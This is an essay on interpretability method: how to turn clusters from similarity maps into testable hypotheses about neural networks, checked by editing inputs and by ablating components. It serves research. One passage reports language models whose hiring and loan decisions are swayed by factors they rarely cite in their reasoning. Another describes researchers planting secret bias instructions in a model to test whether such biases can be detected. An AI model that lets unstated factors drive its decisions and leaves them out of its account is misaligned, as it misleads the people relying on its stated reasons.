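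Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. A network that had learned both features looked much like one that had learned only the easy feature, and very unlike one that had learned only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the bias partly to learning order, because the features a network learns first tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Complex features also have more than one natural representation, which spreads their variance over more directions.

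The loss kernel measures variation in losses instead of activations, so it need not have the same bias and could even have the opposite one. Losses varied more on mislabelled photographs than on ordinary ones, which suggests that answers that are fragile and hard to learn may dominate a map of covariances. One could test this directly by computing the kernel for Lampinen and colleagues' networks, separately for each output's loss and for the total loss, and checking whether inputs group by the easy digit, the hard sum, or both.

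## From a cluster to a hypothesis that can fail

Even an accurate similarity map doesn't explain the clusters it shows. If dogs still form a cluster after researchers have compared separate chains, held the last layer fixed and matched the photographs for difficulty, then the losses on many photographs of dogs really do vary together, but there are still several possible reasons why. To choose between them, researchers need an explanation specific enough that an experiment could prove it wrong.

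### Standards for exploration

Scientists often define exploratory research as research without a hypothesis fixed in advance. In *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, Feest and Devezer discuss an influential 2012 version of this view. In that version, statistics are invalid, or "wonky", when researchers test a hypothesis on the data that inspired it, but such analyses are acceptable if the researchers label them exploratory. Feest and Devezer think this is too permissive. They point out that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or reliable equipment, and they see no reason to expect misused statistics to lead to discoveries.

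In their account, good exploration varies conditions systematically in an area where it is not yet clear which concepts apply. Researchers should state their starting assumptions and report ordinary and negative results as well as surprises. For a similarity map, this would mean varying the sampler's settings and the similarity measure, then reporting which groups failed to appear. It would also mean looking beyond WordNet, which has no branch for "fluffy things on white backgrounds".

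Feest and Devezer also warn that data collected for one purpose limit what a later exploration can find. ImageNet's photographs, for example, were collected to test classifiers. If the collection contains hardly any line drawings, a map of it can't show how the network treats line drawings.

An exploration can produce false leads and still be good, if it searches broadly and some of the leads are worth following. A test should have been likely to fail if the hypothesis were false. Feest and Devezer doubt that preregistration is what separates testing from exploration, since an honest researcher's data can support a hypothesis whether or not anyone registered it beforehand. That is true, but someone working from a map chooses a cluster, a sampler setting and a component from many candidates, and a written plan lets readers see that these choices came before the result.

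A tool can also be good for exploring but poor for testing. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) uses this distinction to reconcile conflicting results about sparse autoencoders. The negative results come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, autoencoder features added no predictive power to a simple classifier that used the model's own activations. In another, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than autoencoders at making a model mention a chosen concept. The positive results come from tasks where the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

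Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because an autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the activations it reconstructs, so it has no advantage in detecting a known concept. But an autoencoder does provide a list of candidate concepts, which a classifier trained on one concept can't do. Similarity maps are also useful for finding candidates. Someone who already suspects the dog-head neuron would learn more by switching it off than by drawing a map, but a map might show them a group of photographs they wouldn't have thought to compare.

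This partly answers a complaint by Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, that interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". They recommend exploring models with prompts instead, then running structured studies that vary one aspect of a prompt at a time. In one of their examples, early exploration with GPT-4 suggested many new abilities, but later studies found that some were narrower than they looked. For example, the model could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding the same one.

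### Strengthening a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. They showed how to improve a vague hypothesis about neurons that respond to a particular feature. Adapted to dogs in Inception, their four versions would be:

- **Very weak:** Dog neurons are the foundation of how the network recognises dogs.
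- **Weak:** If dog neurons are important, we should find some.
- **Average:** If the network needs dog neurons to reach its full accuracy, ablating them should lower its accuracy.
- **Strong:** Ablating a dog neuron should lower accuracy on photographs of dogs in proportion to how selectively the neuron responds to dogs. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a dog direction that is spread over many neurons should do more damage.

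No experiment could refute the first version, because "foundation" has no definite meaning here. An experiment could refute the second, but finding dog neurons would establish little. For example, researchers once found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which ablating it hardly affected the model's ability to detect sentiment. The third version specifies an experiment and its expected result. The fourth also specifies which inputs performance should drop on, by how much, and what to expect if a rival explanation is right.

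Six years later, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, rate causal work on networks as more often "weakly to moderately falsifiable". They find that intervening on a proposed feature often affects several behaviours, or affects similar inputs differently, and that several features can seem to control the same behaviour. For example, researchers found a feature for refusing requests using text formatted as chat, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. A researcher who had written down which kinds of text the feature should work on would have known whether this result counted as a failure.

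### A procedure

Someone who wants to get from a cluster to a testable hypothesis could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a cluster that appears in separate groups of chains and over a range of sampler settings.
2. Describe what its members have in common using only half of them, then check whether the description picks out the other half from among non-members.
3. List other explanations that would produce the same cluster.
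4. Find inputs on which the explanations disagree.
5. Name a component that the hypothesis holds responsible.
6. Write down the intervention, the size of the expected effect, and the result that would refute the hypothesis.

The third and fourth steps are the easiest to skip. For the dog cluster, a researcher might compare these explanations:

| Explanation | What new photographs should show |
|---|---|
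| The photographs share likely wrong labels | Dogs that the network never confuses with other breeds don't correlate with the cluster |
| They share a surface form, such as fur on a carpet | Cats on carpets correlate with the cluster, and short-haired dogs on snow don't |
| They are equally difficult | Difficult teapots correlate with the cluster, and easy dogs don't |
| They depend on the dog-head neuron | Dogs with their heads out of view don't correlate with the cluster |

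More than one of these can be true. If dogs with hidden heads drop out, the reason could also be that they are harder to recognise, so the researcher would have to compare them with dogs that are equally hard to recognise but have visible heads. These are all predictions about correlations, so even a perfect match for the last row would only make the neuron a good candidate for ablation.

Sometimes the available data can't separate the explanations. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el" might detect men, or it might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession. Both interpretations fit every training sentence. To choose between them, a researcher would need sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

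### Circular analysis

An analysis is circular if a researcher selects something because of a pattern in the data, then uses the same data to measure the pattern. Suppose someone ablates 1,000 neurons one at a time and measures how much more each ablation reduces the network's performance on photographs of dogs than on other photographs. If none of the neurons has any real effect and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate will be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. That would easily pass the usual threshold of about 2 if that neuron were the only one tested. On new photographs, the estimate for the same neuron would be zero on average.

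Splitting a cluster in half only partly solves this problem. The second half had no influence on the description, so it is a fair test of the description. But those photographs are in the cluster because their losses correlated with the others, so measuring their correlation again would be circular. To test whether losses on dog photographs co-vary, the researcher needs photographs that were never on the map.

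A test of co-variation needs fresh draws of the weights as well as fresh photographs. Suppose that a network's behavior on photographs of dogs depends on one component and its behavior on photographs of cars depends on another, and that by chance the disturbances of the two components have a correlation of 0.2 across the sampled weights. New photographs of dogs and cars will show the same coincidence if the experimenter runs them through the same disturbed networks. If the hypothesis is about networks of this type in general, the test also needs newly trained networks.

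### How a map can nominate components

The loss kernel can't say which component to ablate, because the sampler disturbs all the weights at once. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, address this by measuring how each component of a language model responds to a small change in the training data. They mix a small share *h* of some other text, with distribution *q*′, into the original distribution *q*:

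*q*ₕ = (1 − *h*)*q* + *hq*′.

The susceptibility of a quantity φ is the rate at which its expected value changes as *h* rises from zero, divided by *n*β. By the fluctuation-dissipation identity, it equals −Cov(φ, Δ*L*), where Δ*L* is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. Estimating it therefore doesn't require retraining the model.

To tie this to a component *C*, they divide the weights into those inside it and those outside it, *u*, and choose

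φ_C(*w*) = δ(*u* − *u*\*) [*L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*)].

The delta function restricts attention to settings where every weight outside the component has its trained value, so φ_C measures how much changes to *C* alone raise the overall loss. For a single token *y* after a context *x*, the component's susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − *L*),

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token.

Baker and colleagues subtract the component's average over all tokens from χ, then interpret the sign of the result. If it is negative, changes to the component that make the model worse overall tend to make it worse at this token too, and they take this to suggest that the component helps to predict the token. If it is positive, the same changes tend to make the token more probable, so the component may be lowering the token's probability.

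They computed susceptibilities for a small transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. Earlier work had identified five of the 16 heads as an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has appeared in a text and "Prior" comes up again, the circuit makes "Art" more likely.

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and made a response matrix for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most. The first direction accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was roughly the same for every head and was related to where words begin and end. The second direction accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the circuit exactly, with positive weights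 for the five induction heads and negative weights for the other 11. The same was true in all four copies of the model they trained from different random starts.

So a table of covariances can contain enough information to identify a real circuit, but Baker and colleagues already knew which heads to look for. Without that knowledge, they might not have pursued a pattern that explained 0.4% of the variance. The third direction was less clear. It gave positive weights to five heads, only three of which earlier work had linked to matching brackets.

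A researcher would still have to ablate the candidate heads. Baker and colleagues found only a very small correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after an ablation. They reasonably cite this as evidence that susceptibilities aren't redundant, but it also means that a large susceptibility doesn't guarantee a large ablation effect on the same token.

### What nearness can mean

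*Towards Spectroscopy* applies the same measure to Pythia-14M, using 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 text collections. Many of the 510 resulting clusters group tokens by function. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from those used for formatting.

This is evidence against the simplest surface-form explanation, that clusters contain identical tokens. The asterisks could still be in different clusters because one use occurs in maths problems and the other in ordinary prose. The opening bracket is a better example. It has three clusters for functions, as in *f*(*x*), and two for multiple-choice options, as in (a). Both uses are common in maths problems, so document type is a less likely explanation.

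The researchers also compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features. They counted a match if some feature was unusually active on a cluster's tokens and had low activity on tokens from other clusters. They found matches for 259 clusters (50.8%). However, the features came from Pythia-70M, a larger model, because none were available for Pythia-14M. A match therefore shows that two methods, applied to two models, respond to a similar pattern in text, but it can't show that the tokens in a cluster share a component in Pythia-14M. It would also help to know how often the same procedure finds a match for groups of tokens that share only their spelling.

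The study's theory explains why nearby tokens are ambiguous evidence. It describes the data distribution as a combination of patterns, called modes, and shows that a token's vector of susceptibilities is

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(*xy*) χ_αβ − χ̄.

Here s_αβ measures how much a pair of patterns, one in the context and one in the continuation, accounts for *y* following *x*. It depends only on the data. χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero.

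Two tokens can have similar vectors because they follow their contexts for similar reasons, which makes their values of s_αβ similar. Their vectors can also be similar when the tokens differ greatly in a pattern to which the model doesn't respond, because that difference is multiplied by a χ_αβ close to zero. Finally, the vector has only one number for each attention head, far fewer than there are patterns, so different patterns can produce nearly the same vector.

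The same problem arises with photographs. A beagle and a foxhound might be neighbours because the network detects both by their ears, or because it has never learned to tell them apart. If the network's answers reliably distinguish the two breeds, the second explanation is ruled out. If it confuses them, their nearness is weaker evidence of a specialised dog mechanism.

### From clusters to circuits

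Other researchers have used clusters of inputs to guide a search for circuits. *Towards Spectroscopy* describes how Michaud and colleagues (2023) clustered tokens by the gradients of a language model's loss. Marks and colleagues (2024) then used this technique to group tokens, and looked for circuits of sparse autoencoder features for each group. The clusters let them search for circuits without first deciding which behaviours to study.

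Michaud and colleagues found that within most of their clusters, the token being predicted was the same. A circuit for such a cluster might therefore only raise the probability of that token, whatever the reason for predicting it. A researcher could check this by testing the circuit on contexts where the same token follows for a different reason. Those contexts should be new, because a circuit selected to explain a group of tokens tends to fit that group well.

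AI agents can now do some of this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes several explanations for when a feature activates. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then runs them through the model. It ranks the explanations on seven measures and revises them for several rounds. In one case, the first explanation was that a feature responds to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that informal French was the main trigger.

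The overall results are less convincing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the explanations, one of the revised versions was the best for 79% of features. But each original was compared with up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would be the best 80% of the time by chance. The figure was 83% for Claude 4 Sonnet, but on only 60 features, and 64% for GPT-4o mini, so GPT-4o mini's original explanations were the best more often than chance would predict. Newer models may well do better.

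The agent can also change a feature's activation to see how the model's output changes, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando made this test optional, and the ranking doesn't use it by default. A high-ranking explanation may therefore accurately predict when a feature activates even if the feature has no effect on the model's answers.

### A hypothesis about addition and division

The arithmetic transformer that Adam and colleagues trained is a good subject for the whole procedure. Its additions and divisions formed separate clusters, with covariances near zero between them, which suggests that the network might use different components for the two tasks. Adam and colleagues reported no ablations, so the hypothesis and thresholds below illustrate what a test could look like.

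At least three other explanations are possible. The network might do both tasks with the same components, and the clusters might come from the symbols, since the tasks share neither input symbols nor answer symbols. Division might also be more fragile, so that most disturbances affect it more than addition. Or the network might have backup components, so that ablating any single component would do little.

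An easy first check on the role of the symbols is to hold fixed the weights that belong to individual symbols, disturb only the rest, and compute the kernel again. If the clusters disappear, the symbols were probably responsible.

If they remain, the next step is to choose components. A two-layer network is small enough to search without using susceptibilities to narrow the choice. The experimenter can ablate every attention head and every layer's block of neurons in turn, using half of the problems on the map. *A* is the component whose ablation harms addition most relative to division, and *D* is the component whose ablation harms division most relative to addition.

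Ablating a component by replacing its output with the average over all problems might remove the information about which task the network is doing. Averaging over problems of the same task is safer, because it removes information about the particular numbers but keeps information about the task.

The written hypothesis could then be:

> On problems that were not on the map and that the network answers correctly, ablating *A* raises the average loss by at least 1 for additions and by at most 0.1 for divisions. Ablating *D* raises it by at least 1 for divisions and by at most 0.1 for additions.

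For comparison, guessing at random among 97 answers gives a loss of about 4.6. A rise of 1 in the loss divides the probability of the correct answer by about 2.7, while a rise of 0.1 lowers it by about 10%. There are 9,409 possible additions and 9,312 possible divisions. The map contains 5,000 of each, which leaves more than 4,300 problems outside it for each task.

| Explanation | Ablating *A* | Ablating *D* |
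|---|---|---|
| Separate components | Harms addition only | Harms division only |
| Shared components, separate symbols | Harms both by similar amounts | Harms both by similar amounts |
| Division is more fragile | Harms division more | Harms division more |
| Backup components | Harms neither much | Harms neither much |

The hypothesis fails if any of the four effects misses its threshold. The test includes both components because fragility could explain equally well why ablating *D* harms division more than addition, but it can't explain why ablating *A* harms addition and spares division.

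If neither ablation has much effect, the hypothesis as written is wrong, but the tasks might still be separate. Baker and colleagues cite several studies in which later layers of a language model compensated for an ablated component. The experimenter could then write a new hypothesis about groups of components, and would need to test it on problems that the first test hadn't used.

The small third cluster makes a second test possible. It contains divisions whose first number is 0, so they all have the answer 0. Noise in the last layer could have grouped them by this shared label, since Adam and colleagues mention deleting links between inputs with the same label only for ImageNet. Neither a shared label nor a shared first symbol can be enough on its own, because divisions with the answer 5 and divisions that start with 5 didn't form clusters of their own. But only the zero divisions share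 both, and the two effects might add up.

Alternatively, the network may have learned a shortcut, answering 0 whenever the first number is 0. If the shortcut bypasses *D*, ablating *D* should harm other divisions and leave the zero divisions almost unchanged. If the zero divisions form a cluster only because of their symbols and labels, ablation should harm them about as much as the rest. About half of the 96 zero divisions were not on the map, which is enough to detect a difference that large.

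## Testing a hypothesis by editing inputs

Researchers can test some explanations of a cluster by editing the inputs, without changing the network. Suppose many photographs in the dog cluster show carpets. Researchers can replace the carpet with snow in one of these photographs and leave the dog as it is. Separate photographs of dogs on snow would be a weaker comparison because they also differ in lighting, breed and distance, and editing the same photograph avoids most of those differences.

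Editing can have an effect of its own, for example by leaving odd edges around the dog. The researcher therefore also needs a control edit, such as replacing the carpet with a different carpet. The estimated effect is the average, over many photographs, of

ℓ(*x*_edit) − ℓ(*x*_control).

Suppose the loss on a photograph of a beagle on a carpet is 0.2. Replacing the carpet with a different carpet raises the loss to 0.5, and replacing it with snow raises the loss to 0.9. The effect of changing carpet to snow is the difference between the two edited photographs, which is 0.4 rather than 0.7.

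This measures whether the carpet affects the network's answer, which doesn't establish that the carpet explains the cluster. The network might rely on carpets even if the losses vary together because the photographs share a wrong label. To test the explanation for the cluster, the researcher would have to recompute the correlations using the edited photographs and check whether those photographs become less correlated with the others. The studies below all measure the effect on the network's answer.

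An edit can also test whether a difference between inputs is irrelevant to a model. One cluster in *Towards Spectroscopy* contains the variable names *h*, *u* and *y* used in multiplications. If the three play the same role, replacing *h* with *u* throughout a formula should hardly change the model's other predictions.

### Why new data aren't enough

Even when a correlation recurs in new data, an edit is still needed to test whether the feature itself affects the model's output. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined which photographs of people several vision-language models (models that match pictures with text) rank highest for the word "person". In one model's top results, the share of smiling people was 12.3 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. In a second collection the difference was 6.0 points, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction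 in both. But if smiling people are more likely to face the camera in both collections, the model could be responding to that instead. Editing a smile onto the same face would separate the effect of smiling from that of facing the camera.

A correlation in the training data doesn't show that a model uses it, either. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether the models use cues like this, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue without changing the correct answer. They then measured the change in the probability of the label associated with the cue. The edits confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which had trained on the same data.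 They confirmed none of the cues on a sentiment task.

### Noodles and the activation atlas

In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI used a map to find edits that change a classifier's answer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, worked with Inception-v1, the same network that Adam and colleagues later used for the loss kernel. They made their map, or atlas, in four steps:

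1. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. They used UMAP to arrange the million activation vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together.
3. They laid a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce similar activations in the network.

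In an atlas of a middle layer, animal heads are followed by fur, then legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. The atlas maps activation similarity rather than functional correlation.

Carter and colleagues also estimated how much each activation vector *h* supports a given label by taking its dot product with the gradient of that label's score. To compare "frying pan" with "wok", they arranged the generated pictures from left to right by the difference in support. Pictures that looked like noodles were on the wok side.

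The map alone therefore showed that noodle-like activations occur in the network and that, by a linear estimate, they favour "wok" over "frying pan". The estimate could be wrong for a change as large as adding a plate of noodles. The average vector for a grid cell also may not be close to any vector the network produces.

Carter and colleagues tested the idea by pasting a small picture of noodles into photographs of frying pans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, noodles in the corner fooled the network 45% of the time. Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for various pairs of labels, each on 1,000 training photographs. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended label in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers also chose the best corner and size. The most effective patches worked up to 93% of the time.

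As a control, the researchers pasted in a patch of random noise to check that the patches weren't just hiding part of the original object. This control doesn't rule out the possibility that any food would have worked as well as noodles. A patch of rice or salad would have been a stricter control. The noise patch would also need to be tried in the same corners, because a patch with an independent 10% chance of working in each of the four corners would work in at least one of them 34% of the time.

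A baseball patch seems to have worked for a different reason than the noodles did. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side resembled a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark", and enlarging it changed the answer to "baseball". They think the network uses the same detector for a ball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. For the noodles, they suspect the training set had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. The baseball patch therefore probably exploits a visual resemblance and the noodle patch an association in the training data, but we can't tell these explanations apart from the change in the answer alone.

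These edits showed that adding noodles can cause Inception to answer "wok". They didn't show which neurons are responsible or whether the effect passes through the activations that had suggested the test. Carter and colleagues warn that they tried the patches on only one network, that many pictures in the atlas don't lead to an effective patch, and that some comparisons between labels don't lead to any.

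### Horses and spectral relevance analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, which groups photographs by which pixels contributed to a classifier's answer. Researchers can use it to search whole datasets for signs that a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

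The first step is to make a heat map for each photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues start with the model's score for "horse" and pass it backwards through the model, layer by layer. Each unit's share is divided among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. At the end, every pixel *p* has a relevance *R*ₚ, and the relevances add up to the score:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*).

They then shrink the heat maps to 20 by 20 cells and link each map to the few most similar to it. They use spectral clustering to look for groups of maps with few links between them. This method computes the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the links, and each well-separated group contributes one eigenvalue close to zero. If the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, there are probably four groups.

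Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of a picture and feeds the result into a linear classifier. It had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters among the horses:

- photographs where the relevant pixels showed a horse and rider
- portrait-format photographs where they showed a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom
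- photographs where they showed hurdles and other riding equipment
- landscape-format photographs where they showed a source tag

The tag probably produced two clusters because heat maps record locations, and the tag ends up in different places when tall and wide photographs are shrunk to the same square. The number of clusters can therefore exceed the number of cues that a model uses.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag. The researchers had already noticed this while looking through individual heat maps, so the clustering recovered a known problem. The clusters added an overview of how the classifier handled horses across the whole collection. But a heat map is an estimate of which parts of an image affect the model's output, and checking that estimate requires editing the image.

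When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer detected a horse. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The classifier correctly detected no horse in that picture, but it detected one when they added the tag. The two car pictures differed only in the tag, so odd edges around the car can't explain the change. The meadow may still have contributed, since this classifier relied heavily on backgrounds.

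A deep neural network provided another control. Its output hardly changed when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from the horse photograph, so the edit hadn't made the horse itself hard to recognise. The two models had nearly the same average precision on horses, 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the deep network, so their test scores didn't reveal that they used different cues. Because the researchers demonstrated the edits on individual photographs, the results show that the tag can determine the Fisher vector classifier's output but don't measure how often it does.

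The clustering led to a discovery about aeroplanes. The deep network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly blue sky, and one cluster of heat maps showed relevance in the padding. They had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding method then strongly affected the network's output. Here, more clearly than with the horses, a heat map led to a hypothesis and then to a test.

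Neither set of edits explains what happens inside the models. The Fisher vector classifier might respond to the shapes of letters, or to any sharp edges in the lower left corner. Replacing the tag with meaningless marks of the same size would help distinguish these possibilities, though it wouldn't identify the features involved. For the aeroplanes, it remains unknown which of the deep network's neurons respond to the padding.

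Researchers still use the method. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) used it to find that a skin-cancer classifier relied on rulers in the images when predicting melanoma. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested it on a case with a known answer by colouring half of a set of handwritten zeros red and leaving all other digits white. The heat maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

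### Résumés and loan applications

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for factors that affect language models' decisions but that the models rarely cite in their written reasoning. The researchers first clustered the inputs, then edited them to test for these factors. They studied seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students.

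For each task, the researchers sorted the inputs into ten clusters and showed a language model three examples from each. The language model then proposed properties that might matter. The researchers used the clusters only to get varied examples. A separate text-embedding model produced the clusters, so they reflect similarities between the texts rather than how the tested models treat them.

The researchers then had a language model write two versions of each input, one that emphasised a property and one that removed it. They tested each property on a pool of 766 to 2,500 inputs, far more than the 30 used to form the hypotheses, and corrected for the number of properties tested. Only pairs whose two versions received different decisions count as evidence. For example, if a model accepts only the version emphasising the property in 70 of 1,000 pairs and only the version without it in 30,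 the effect is 4 percentage points.

One new effect was that QwQ-32B invited candidates to interview 4.0 percentage points more often when their résumés showed Spanish ability, although the job description didn't mention languages. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants with a minority religion. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates, typically by 3 to 5 points, usually without citing gender.

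The researchers also tested the procedure on biases they had planted. They gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain properties, and the procedure detected 85% of these biases, with the correct direction every time. This is good evidence that it can detect what affects a decision. Like the noodle patches, the procedure treats the model as a black box.

### Limits of edited inputs

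An edited input may be unlike anything the network saw in training. For example, photographs of frying pans rarely have a square of noodles in one corner, and Inception might respond differently to noodles in the pan. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) instead generates pairs of scenes from descriptions that differ in whether they include the suspected attribute. These pictures can look more natural than a collage, but regenerating the whole scene can also change the lighting or the main object, so researchers often have to choose between a realistic edit and a small one.

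Even a small edit can change several properties at once. Replacing a carpet with snow removes the carpet, but it also adds a background that the network may associate with huskies. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) points out that a minor edit to text can drastically alter its meaning. Arcuschin and colleagues dropped 42% of their candidate properties because a language model judged that the edits changed something else too. Spanish ability is also a clue to a candidate's background, so they ran a follow-up control for multilingualism in general. The results suggested that part of the effect was ethnic or cultural.

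The size of an effect also depends on how the researcher edits the input. Arcuschin and colleagues tested gender with several edits, such as changing pronouns, changing first names or adding words that state the gender. For Claude Sonnet 4, the significant effects in hiring ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points. Each result therefore applies to a particular edit, and calling it "the effect of gender" assumes the edits are interchangeable.

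Newer tools are designed to isolate properties better. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) splits a large vision model's representation of an image into separate components of meaning, so that an edit can target one of them. This helps only if the vision model separates the properties the researcher cares about.

Changing one property at a time can miss effects that properties have together. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) mapped the neurons of an ImageNet classifier by the kinds of picture that activate them. Neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people were relevant to the label "ox". To test this, the researchers generated pictures with these features but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When the generated pictures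 had only one of the features, the real ox scored higher in more than 98% of random pairs of a generated picture and a real photograph. With all three features, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of the generated pictures.

Finally, editing an input doesn't show which components produce an answer, because the edit can change activations throughout the network. Covering the snouts in photographs of a beagle facing left and a terrier facing right would probably raise Inception's loss on both, even though the network has separate pathways for the two directions. That result would be evidence that both answers depend on snouts, but not that they depend on the same neurons. To find the neurons, an experimenter has to intervene inside the network.

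## Testing a hypothesis by intervening on components

Two components can respond to the same inputs even when only one affects the network's answer. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, describes an example. When researchers asked a language model "What is the color of grass?", two of its features for the colour green became active. Both responded to similar texts and made similar words more likely. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

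The other feature mattered for a different question. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, the code web pages use for the colour, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A claim that a component matters therefore has to specify the inputs for which it matters.

The researchers also tested whether descriptions of features can predict which one will matter. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group. Placing the right feature first scored 0 and placing it last scored 1, so a random order would average 0.5. Opus averaged 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes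 and the later features it connects to. Ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but even with the fuller descriptions, Opus could not reliably identify the feature that inhibition had shown to matter.

### Cross-ablation

The simplest way to test whether two inputs share a component is to switch it off and compare the damage. For a component *C* and a set of inputs *S*, the effect is

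*E*(*C*, *S*) = average over *S* of [loss with *C* off − loss with *C* on].

Suppose switching off the dog-head neuron raises the average loss by 0.8 on beagles, 0.7 on terriers and 0.05 on teapots. This supports the claim that the two breeds share the neuron. If the loss on terriers rises by only 0.05 instead, the evidence is against sharing. If the loss on teapots also rises by 0.75, the two breeds share the neuron, but it isn't specific to dogs. We can test the hypothesis about addition and division with the same comparison, using two components instead of one.

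Removing any part of a network tends to do some harm, so the experimenter also has to ablate random components of the same kind and number. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) took the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule in several language models and replaced their activations with an average value. Performance on new sentences fell by 7.88% on average, but replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the damage did not depend on the choice of units.

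How much two tasks seem to share also depends on the size of the components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. For each task, they estimated which components mattered most on each of 1,000 examples. They then collected the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples, switched off the whole collection, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. Their specificity gap for a task is

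(accuracy lost without its own components) − (average accuracy lost without another task's components).

When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, ablating another task's components did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The average gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method for estimating importance. With single neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

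The individual neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for the larger components. Two addition problems may therefore share few important neurons, even though almost any two inputs share some larger components. Researchers who claim that inputs share components need to specify whether they mean neurons or larger components.

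When two tasks relied on the same components, earlier researchers took this as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that those components may be necessary for every task. In one model, 17 components were important for all six tasks, and 14 of them were entire blocks of neurons. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to check whether the shared components also matter for unrelated tasks.

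Some shared components pass this test. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations for every pair among 46 tasks in six models. Removing neurons selected on one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found components shared across a wider range of tasks. Ablating the attention heads most important for translation also harmed tasks in a single language, and did more damage than ablating random heads.

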